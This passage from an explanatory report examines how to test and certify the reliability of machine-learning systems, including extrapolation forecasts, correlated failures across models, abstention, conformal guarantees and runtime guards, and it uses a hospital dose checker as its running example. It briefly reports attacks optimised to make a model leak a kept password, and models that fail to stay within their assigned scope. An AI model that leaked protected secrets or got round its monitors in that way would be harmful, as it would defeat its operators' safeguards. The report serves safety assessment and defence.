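The straight-line forecast was less accurate on real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

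They attribute some of these errors to random variation and some to tails that curve away from the straight line. A further shortfall arises when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of input, as in the two-cause example. They argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

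Their solution is to train the model so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training data included attacks of the same kind. The hospital could use this approach for a weakness it has already found, but not for an unknown one, because it would have no examples to train on.

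### A certificate based on the normal distribution

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certification scheme that also relies on extrapolation. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε, of input variations that the system must handle. The developer then tests whether the system meets δ within that domain, without needing access to the system's weights. This division of labour is sensible because the acceptable risk is a public decision and a developer should not choose it after seeing the results.

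For an image classifier, the test has four steps:

1. The developer takes a correctly classified image and makes many randomly altered copies within ε.
2. For each copy, the developer records the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. An Anderson–Darling test checks whether these values fit a normal distribution. If they don't, the developer rescales them with a Box–Cox transformation, which can make a lopsided distribution more symmetrical.
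4. The fitted normal curve gives the probability that the wrong confidence crosses a failure threshold.

The developer repeats this for many images of the same category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

A very low failure estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the results follow a normal curve. Suppose a model's confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.2 across 1,000 altered copies of a pedestrian image, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and any value above 0.5 counts as a failure. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. Without that assumption, 1,000 copies with no failures support only an upper limit of three in 1,000, which is three million times higher.

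Passing a normality test only weakly supports such a long extrapolation, because nearly all the data lie close to the average. Suppose glare at one particular angle affects one copy in 10,000 and raises the wrong confidence to 0.9. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing no such copy, and may then look normally distributed even though the true failure probability is 100,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

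Research on language models gives further reason for doubt, because it shows how poorly a normal distribution can describe rare behaviour. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, a method based on a normal distribution was barely better than giving every token the same best-fitting constant. The normal distribution was also the worse choice in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Parulekar and Liu's errors, on the measure they used for tuning, were typically about five times as large when they assumed normally distributed activations as when they assumed a distribution with heavier tails. None of these studies tested the confidence values that Levy and Perl use.

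Levy and Perl support their method by citing estimates within 1% of exact calculations for small collision-avoidance networks. In a test of language models on inputs with typing errors, the method estimated that a model handled 94.44% of the altered inputs correctly, while an exact count gave 94.61%. This match is impressive because the values often failed the normality test. But the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a target failure rate of one in a billion, so the test shows only that the method can measure common failures.

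The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which for *n* results between 0 and 1, at a confidence of 1 − α, gives:

margin = √[ln(1/α) / (2*n*)]

A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, while a direct test with no failures would need only about 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative, but at this scale it has no practical advantage over direct testing.

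The test also covers only images that the system already classifies correctly. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 20 in unaltered images could therefore pass, unless the regulator set a separate limit on those errors. Levy and Perl describe how to apply the scheme to an automatic braking system, but they present this as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real braking system.

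If the values fail the normality test even after rescaling, the developer may narrow ε to a domain where they pass and mark the rest as uncertified. Restricting approval to conditions with good evidence is reasonable, but a developer who tries many small domains will find some that pass by chance. The values may also stop looking normal just where a second cause of failure begins. For language models, Levy and Perl suggest replacing random typing errors with changes that preserve meaning, because the values are then usually normal. The hospital's certificate would then cover paraphrased orders but not the typing errors its doctors make.

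## When failures come together

The zero-failure bound, the fault tree and the case for a second checker all multiply probabilities as if failures were independent, but an uneven system's failures are unlikely to be independent.

### Repeated and clustered tests

Suppose the hospital has 100 graded orders and runs each one through the dose checker 30 times. It then has 3,000 results but only 100 different orders. How much the repeats add depends on the *within-case correlation*, *r*. This is 0 if two runs of the same order are no more alike than runs of different orders, and 1 if every order gets the same result each time. For *n* results with *m* runs per order, the *effective sample size* is:

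*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.9, the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 111 independent trials (3,000 / 27.1). If there are no failures, the rule of three supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2.7%, rather than the 0.1% it would support if all 3,000 results were independent. This is only a rough guide, because the formula that gives 27.1 describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing no failures.

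The GAIA results of Rabanser and colleagues imply a correlation between repeated runs of the same question of about 0.46 for GPT-5.5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 825 trials for each model, five runs of 165 questions, therefore gave only as much information as roughly 290 and 220 independent trials. A hospital that wants to know the failure rate should spend its money on testing new orders rather than repeating the same ones.

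If testers draw each order at random from a whole year's records, the test results are independent, even if the system's capabilities are uneven and all its failures come from one ward. The results become dependent when testers take orders in blocks, such as everything one ward sent in a night.

The test procedure can also cause failures to occur together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when answers were drawn independently. Groups appeared when every question in a test pass shared the same worked examples in the prompt or the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. If the hospital will use one fixed prompt, it should test that prompt, but it cannot assume that the result holds for another.

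### When a clean record stops helping

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of linked tests. A system fails with probability *x* on any one test, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. The probability of *n* successes in a row is:

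(1 − *x*) · [1 − (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, so at the same overall failure rate, bursts are ten times rarer than single failures would be. The hospital would then need about three million failure-free orders, instead of 300,000, to support its limit of one in 100,000. If λ is 1, the system either passes every case in a test or fails them all, so a system that fails slightly more often than one time in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

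Salako and Zhao apply conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who are mostly, but not entirely, convinced that the tests are independent. Their three assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, a target that assessors used for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Each gives a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that failures cluster. An assessor who ignored that doubt would approach certainty as tests without failures accumulated. When the doubt is included, confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero.

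Confidence falls because even a good system should eventually fail if its tests are independent. After enough tests without a failure, a bad system with perfectly correlated results becomes the more likely explanation. In practice, this could mean that the tests are all too easy or that the test oracle is missing failures.

In their companion paper, Salako and Zhao show that confidence does not collapse if the assessor believes the system may have no faults. If the assessor is 70% confident that it has none and gives positive correlation a 5% chance, confidence levels off at about 93%. Nobody could make such a claim for a learned model. A few isolated failures can also help, because they rule out perfect correlation and allow later successes to raise confidence again.

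The collapse depends on placing all the doubt on the most extreme correlation. A hospital can reasonably rule out such extreme correlation by sampling orders at random and planting failures to check its graders. The model also links each test only to the one before it, so it does not cover failures that recur with a season or a change of staff.

### Programs that vote

Suppose three checkers vote on each order and each fails 1% of the time. The vote fails when at least two of them fail together. If they fail independently, the probability is:

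3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

Now suppose half of each checker's failures have a cause that affects all three. The shared cause alone makes the vote fail on 0.5% of orders, and the remaining failures add very little:

0.005 + 3 × 0.005² ≈ 5 × 10⁻³

The vote now fails about 17 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Three checkers are only twice as reliable as one.

Engineers tried to avoid shared causes of failure in conventional software by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, each version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli (1991) report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software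 Reliability* that the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the result, although some disputed the experiment's credibility.

Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that aircraft require. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together in about one hour in ten billion. If the true rate of shared failures were one in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show none. An engineer who took that result as proof of independence would overstate the reliability of a three-version system more than 300-fold. Experiments can still disprove independence when shared failures are common. But to show that the versions seldom fail together, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as a single program with the same reliability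 target.

### Shared errors between language models

Developers train language models on much of the same public internet text, so models from separate companies may share weak spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers.

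That figure covers only the questions on which both models had already failed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), an August 2026 preprint by independent researchers, reports how often two agents fail on the same task. The researchers gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks and scored the results with fixed code instead of a model. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, one failed on 39% of 6,000 tasks and the other on 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks. Instead, both failed on 36.3%, which was 90% of the tasks on which either failed.

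The first agent passed its work to the second, so some of the overlap may come from the second repeating the first's mistakes. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found strong overlap between agents that worked separately and so could not pass mistakes to each other.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. The formula for effective sample size applies here too, with each judge's verdict counting as one run. Ten judges built on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

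Faulty labels could account for part of the higher figure. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made a mistake on 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be right about 92% of the time. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, even though they shared no weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation between the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that wrong labels matter less.

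*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 forecasting questions. These high correlations are partly due to the uncertainty of the events. If three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, all three are wrong in the same direction.

Even so, voting often gains little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models would pull the vote down even without shared errors. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which makes a wrong majority more likely.

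Adding voters does not remove a weakness they share. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a group with an error correlation of *r* is never worth more than 1/*r* independent voters, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. As the group grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, if each model misreads one clinic's abbreviation 80% of the time, a majority vote of three misreads it about 90% of the time. If there are no such cases, enough voters will still reach the right answer.

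### When a different model helps

Some mixed groups keep enough independence for voting to work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for committees of different models that judge other models' outputs. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%), because the small models made more mistakes.

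The hospital can make better use of a small model than a majority vote does by sending an order to a pharmacist whenever either of two checkers flags it. An overdose then gets through only if both checkers miss it. Suppose the main checker misses 1% of overdoses. If the second checker also misses 1% and the correlation between their misses is 0.56, both miss about one overdose in 180. If the second checker misses 5% but the correlation is 0.07, both miss only about one in 500. The weaker model is the better second checker here, although it may also raise more false alarms. These correlations come from judging answers, and those for overdoses could be quite different.

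Models from different suppliers may still fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one of two identical models with a different one made the pair's failures less correlated, but choosing the replacement from another company did not consistently reduce the correlation further. They tried only one replacement of each kind, and the replacements also differed in ability. However, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed slightly more on wrong answers than models from different companies.

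The hospital can test the two checkers together instead of guessing how correlated their misses are. If it plants 3,000 overdoses and at least one checker catches each one, it can claim with 95% confidence that the pair misses fewer than one in 1,000 overdoses of that kind. The same test works if the second checker is a monitor built on a different principle, such as a fixed dosing table.

### Chains of agents

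A hospital might also split the work among several agents. One could read the order, another find the patient's weight, a third calculate the safe maximum and a fourth compare the two. All four must succeed. Developers usually multiply the agents' success rates, but a limit also exists that holds however the failures are linked. If *m* stages succeed with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the probability that all succeed is at least:

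max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1))

It is at most the lowest of the individual probabilities. The limits can be very wide or very narrow:

| Design | If failures are independent | With no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, each succeeding 75% of the time | All succeed 32% of the time | 0% to 75% |
| Four stages, each succeeding 99.999% of the time | All succeed 99.996% of the time | 99.996% to 99.999% |
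| Two redundant checkers, each failing 1% of the time | Both fail 0.01% of the time | 0% to 1% |

For a chain of very reliable stages, the hospital can add up the stages' failure rates instead of assuming that the stages fail independently, and its estimate of the overall failure rate will barely rise. If it drops that assumption for redundant checkers, it can't count on the second checker to lower the failure rate at all.

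When failures tend to coincide, multiplying the success rates of the steps in a chain underestimates the chain's reliability. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' pairs of identical models, the product of the success rates was 38%, but both agents succeeded on 60% of tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a certificate with three tiers, depending on what the developer has measured:

- Tier 0 applies when the developer has run the whole chain on the same cases and counted its successes. The certificate is an ordinary lower confidence limit on the success rate.
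- Tier 1 uses the success rates of single stages and of groups of stages. A program searches every pattern of linked failures that fits these measurements and reports the worst.
- Tier 2 fits a standard statistical model of the links. Bhardwaj and colleagues use it only as a diagnostic and do not certify with it.

Tier 1 was tested on four agents and 717 tasks, 53.3% of which were completed by all four agents. With results for single agents and pairs, the program could certify a success rate of only 24.6%. Adding results for every group of three raised this to 41.2%. A direct Tier 0 calculation would give about 50%, so Tier 1 is useful mainly when the developer cannot run the whole chain.

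They reject Tier 2 because of a simulation with two patterns of failure that look identical when only single stages and pairs are measured. The stages all succeed together 39.2% of the time in the first pattern and 33.0% in the second. When the fitted model was based on the first pattern but the second was true, a limit that should have been correct in 95% of trials was correct in 36% with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because with more data the limit varied less around the wrong value.

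The certificate no longer requires agents to be independent of one another, but it still requires independent tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this and found only weak dependence between successive tasks. Their agents also failed far too often for safety-critical use, and when failures are much rarer, Tier 0 again relies on the rule of three.

### One weak spot in many copies

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use identical copies of the dose checker, and each processes 1,000 orders a day. At the permitted failure rate of one in 100,000, the copies together miss an average of ten overdoses a day. If the failures were independent, they would almost never miss more than 30 in a day.

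Now suppose the checker fails only when a manufacturer changes the concentration of a common drug, which happens on one day in 1,000. On that day, 1% of orders contain an overdose that every copy misses. The average is still one failure in 100,000 orders, but all 10,000 failures fall on the same day. Pharmacists, antidotes and intensive-care beds could cope with ten overdoses a day across the country, but not with 10,000.

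Tests are also likely to miss such a day. If one hospital tests the checker on 300,000 orders over 300 days, it has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 5% if failures were independent. If all 1,000 hospitals test it on the same day, they collect a million orders but have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. The number of days and conditions in a test can therefore matter more than the number of orders.

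Human pharmacists' errors are also partly correlated, because they use the same reference books and a hard night can tire a whole shift. But pharmacists differ in training and habits, so some would probably notice the new concentration and warn the others. A frozen model keeps making the same mistake until someone intervenes.

There is little direct evidence on how fleets of identical models fail compared with human staff. The closest is a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which each of up to 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms each picking a language model at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and human recruiters would also have agreed about many of them. The simulation therefore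 shows that different models make similar decisions, but not how many more people they wrongly exclude than human recruiters would.

A limit on failures per order does not distinguish between ten missed overdoses every day and 10,000 missed on a single day out of every 1,000. A regulator who wants to prevent the second outcome would need a separate limit on how many failures a single cause can produce before someone stops the system.

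## Confining the system to the cases it handles well

If a system is reliable on some cases and weak on others, engineers can approve it only for the reliable cases and keep the others away from it. The hospital did this when it restricted the dose checker to adults. The approach works only if someone can describe where the reliable cases end and something stops the other cases from reaching the system.

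### Operating limits for a camera

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, wrote operating limits for a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. They began with the aircraft's position and attitude, which must stay within six ranges:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
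| Angle of descent | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the centre line | up to 4° either way |
| Heading relative to the runway | up to 10° either way |
| Pitch | level to 8° nose down |
| Roll | up to 10° either way |

An object detector can't easily identify which of two parallel runways the pilot wants, so the system may be used only when the aircraft is on the approach path of a single runway. That runway must also be fully visible and have the standard stripes at its threshold. The designers of the whole aircraft have to agree to each restriction, because it reduces the situations in which pilots can use the system. Engineers must then translate the restrictions into properties of images, for example by expressing permitted weather as ranges of brightness and contrast.

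The manufacturer also has to ensure that the system switches off outside its limits. This is fairly easy for position and attitude, which other instruments measure without the camera, but harder for weather. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for the same task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, but they could test only the geometric limits because the image records contained no weather or lighting data. They found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images were within those limits.

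### Models whose weak spots have no visible edge

The hospital can set similar limits on anything an order records, such as the patient's age or the name of the drug, and a simple program can enforce them. But a language model's weak spots may not match any recorded field. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), models did better in common specialties such as gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in niche surgical fields. A hospital could use that pattern to set rough limits, but each specialty's score is an average over many kinds of case.

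Even when a model is trained for a single subject, its scope is hard to define exactly. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes such specialised models, raises the question of where the analysis of one kind of beam ends and general structural mechanics begins. It describes defining a formal boundary as an open engineering problem.

Developers often limit a general-purpose model only by telling it what it may answer. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models that had instructions to stick to a narrow purpose. The models frequently failed to refuse requests outside that purpose when the wording made the requests look relevant. The hospital should therefore enforce its limits with separate software and not rely on the model to recognise them.

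### The arithmetic of abstention

Where nobody can draw the boundary in advance, a system can abstain case by case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the costs of errors and rejections. Two measures describe the result. If a system gives *C* correct answers and *E* wrong ones on *N* cases and abstains on the rest, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines them as:

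coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

failure rate on accepted cases = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

Suppose the dose checker gives the wrong verdict on 2% of orders. A detector catches 90% of these failures and also rejects 10% of the correct verdicts. (The figures are invented.) For 10,000 orders, the result is:

| | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected and sent to a pharmacist | 980 | 180 | 1,160 |
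| Accepted | 8,820 | 20 | 8,840 |

Coverage is about 88%, and the failure rate on accepted orders is 20 / 8,840, or about 0.23%, roughly a ninth of the original rate. At 1,000 orders a day and two minutes per order, pharmacists would spend just under four hours a day checking the rejected orders, compared with 33 hours for all orders.

To reach one failure in 100,000 accepted orders at the same false alarm rate, the detector would have to catch about 99.96% of failures, missing only one in about 2,300. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to test the detector on about 6,800 wrong verdicts and find that it caught them all. At a failure rate of 2%, that means grading about 340,000 orders, of which the system would accept about 300,000. The hospital would need the same number of failure-free orders without a detector. Abstention can therefore make the system safer, but it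 doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets the target.

The detector's 90% is also an average. Suppose the 20 missed failures all involve one type of order that makes up 1% of the total. The checker would then be wrong on more than a fifth of the orders of that type that it accepts.

### How well current detectors work

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six language models as content moderators and compared two ways of dropping half the cases. When the models dropped cases at random, the error rate was 13.6% for the best model and 46.4% for the worst. Dropping the cases they were least confident about lowered these rates to 4.4% and 33.2%, and all six models improved. But 4.4% is still 4,400 times the hospital's limit, and someone else would have to handle the dropped cases.

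A confidence score that works on one task may do little on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a confidence score based on models checking their own answers. On a set of science questions, replacing a simpler score based on the likelihood of the answer's words with this one reduced the error rate of a small model, Qwen-7B, from 36.9% to 27.1% at 80% coverage. On questions designed to test truthfulness, the error rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a different likelihood score did better.

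Raising the confidence threshold reliably lowers the failure rate only if the system scores higher on cases it is more likely to get right, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) explains. Rabanser and colleagues found that the confidence of some much stronger agents barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on the runway task:

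- The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating limits.
- The second rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images.
- The third examined numbers inside the network just before its output and rejected the image if they fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

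The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The published rates give these results:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Coverage | Failure rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 23% | 80% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 81% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 89% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 59% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the good images, so errors were only slightly less common among the accepted images than in the full set. The first two monitors did hardly better than rejecting images at random. Although the camera's limits were carefully written, they mostly did not match where the network performed poorly.

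Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave the system with too little availability for safety-critical use. They used a small network, simple monitors and a strict definition of a correct detection, so an improved design could do much better.

They also tested images with added blur, fog and noise. The monitor for unusual images let no errors through at a moderate level of defocus blur, but only because it rejected every image. With another kind of blur, it caught less than a sixth of the errors. This approach is most useful against plainly strange inputs. It offers little protection against a weakness like the dose checker's trouble with liquid medicines, because those orders look ordinary.

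### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* turns a confidence score into a guarantee without assuming that the score is any good. The hospital takes *n* graded orders that it did not use in training and gives each a misfit score, which is high when the model considered the correct verdict unlikely. It chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position *k*, where:

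*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 orders and an α of 1%, *k* is 990. For each new order, the checker lists every verdict whose misfit is no higher than the threshold. If the list contains only "accept" or only "flag", the checker acts on that verdict. Otherwise the order goes to a pharmacist.

If the new order comes from the same mix as the graded ones, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the list includes the correct verdict.

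This guarantee holds only on average over all orders. If newborns account for 1% of orders, the list could be wrong for every newborn and the guarantee would still hold. The average also includes lists that contain both verdicts, which can never be wrong. If the checker lists both verdicts for half of the orders and is wrong on 1% of all orders, it is wrong on 2% of the orders it decides itself. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of orders changes.

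Researchers have tried to extend such guarantees to separate groups of cases, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). The hospital could calibrate the checker separately for each task type, but only for types that someone has listed. With an α of one in 100,000, it would also need at least 99,999 graded orders of each type. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, so no threshold exists and the checker would have to list both verdicts every time.

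### A simple guard around a complex controller

Another kind of monitor checks whether a specific danger is close, regardless of the model's confidence. Engineers call this *runtime assurance*. Its usual form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes four parts: a learned controller that normally runs the system, a monitor that watches a safety condition, a simple verified controller in reserve, and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers. Engineers let the learned controller act only while the safety condition holds, instead of trying to verify it.

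*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set area. A learned system flies the aircraft, a conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over.

Suppose a drone flies towards the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Switching controllers takes half a second, and the measured position may be wrong by 5 metres. (These figures are also invented.) The monitor must take over at a distance of:

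20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) + 5 = 65 metres

Engineers can justify that distance without knowing anything about the neural network. If the network steers the drone toward the boundary once in 100 flight hours and the guard fails in at most one of 100,000 such cases, the drone leaves its area no more than once in ten million hours. This limit holds however uneven the network's capabilities are, provided it steers the drone toward the boundary no more than once in 100 hours.

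Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue that safety claims should depend as little as possible on learned components. When testing alone is not enough, assessors can also rely on their understanding of how a small conventional guard works, but they cannot do this for a large neural network.

The argument is convincing when conventional instruments can measure the danger. It is weaker for a self-driving car, because a guard against hitting pedestrians usually needs another learned system to detect them. If the guard uses the same picture of the road as the main system, it will miss the same pedestrians. Simple automatic braking doesn't need learned perception, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

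### Tasks with no safe condition to check

For many medical and language tasks, nobody can write the safety condition in terms of things a simple program can measure. The hospital can require that a dose not exceed the maximum in a table, but it has no similar rule for whether the drug is right for the patient's illness. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that manage cloud computers. Conventional guards enforce formal conditions, while checks on whether a proposed change is a mistake in meaning remain probabilistic. The necessary facts may also be missing from the input. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard on a model that rewrites text may be unable to distinguish a user writing in a second language from a plagiarist.

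Some language tasks have outputs that software can check. A model can translate an engineer's requirements into a formal language, and a conventional tool can check the result and return any errors so the model can try again. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it doesn't matter how a model produced a design if the design passes checks by assured verification tools. However, a tool that checks only the formal version won't detect whether the model has changed what the engineer meant.

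Medicine also often lacks a safe fallback. A drone can hover and a train can halt, but if the checker blocks an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, the delay may kill the patient. Hospitals therefore usually rely on a person as the fallback.

### People as the fallback

A person can act as a safeguard only if they stay alert, judge the case independently and have enough time. Staying alert gets harder as the system improves. In the abstention example, about one in six orders sent to the pharmacist contains an error. If a better checker fails on only 0.02% of orders and the detector stays the same, the pharmacist still receives about 1,000 of every 10,000 orders, but only about one in 550 of those contains an error. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people in this position typically either ignore the automation or trust it completely.

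The pharmacist's mistakes also count towards the hospital's failure rate. If the pharmacist corrects 90% of the 180 wrong verdicts in the original example, 18 remain. With the 20 that the detector missed, the hospital has 38 failures in 10,000 orders, or 0.38%, well above the 0.23% for accepted orders alone.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, makes independent judgement difficult. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians were offered advice with errors planted in three cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared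 with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which bad advice was worse. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a particular problem for abstention, which is meant to send people the difficult cases.

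Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in half the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable the advice on each case was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so it could be green for wrong advice if those models shared the error.

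Evidence from ordinary care is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments, but this analysis did not measure how often they would catch a mistake.

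The physicians in the Pakistan trial had more than 12 minutes per case, but a pilot may have far less. The runway detector is permitted to operate up to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, a distance an airliner covers in about 77 seconds at a typical approach speed of 140 knots. If a monitor rejects the image at half a nautical mile, the pilot has 13 seconds to understand the problem and act. Pilots can also misread a problem when their instruments are right. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the 1989 Kegworth crash, which killed 47 people. The crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the working engine although several instruments correctly showed that the other one was damaged.

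### The price of a guard

A guard that steps in too often can make a system useless, and an unnecessary intervention can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for a cardboard box may be hit from behind. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design intended to reduce unnecessary interventions by passing some information from the safe controller to the learned one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards add complexity, can introduce failures of their own, and may force the main system to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre because it would trigger the guard.

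One proposal is to add layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, a second system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and an emergency shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, the second layer could be another learned system that changes lanes early, so that the crude emergency brake rarely has to act. If this layer dealt with nine in ten dangerous situations, the brake would have to handle only the remaining one. The safety claim would still depend on the brake, because nobody can show that the two learned systems fail independently.

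Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards, each designed for particular conditions. In a car, one guard might use radar and emergency braking in heavy traffic, and another might use cameras and speed control on a motorway. This could reduce false alarms, but the car would need another assured component to recognise the conditions and choose the right guard.

The hospital could use layers too. A fixed dosing table would block any order above the listed maximum, and a second model would flag doubtful orders for a pharmacist to review. Only the table could support a claim as strong as one failure in 100,000, and that claim would cover only overdoses of drugs listed in the table, for patients whose weight and age the hospital had recorded correctly.

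## Keeping the evidence valid after approval

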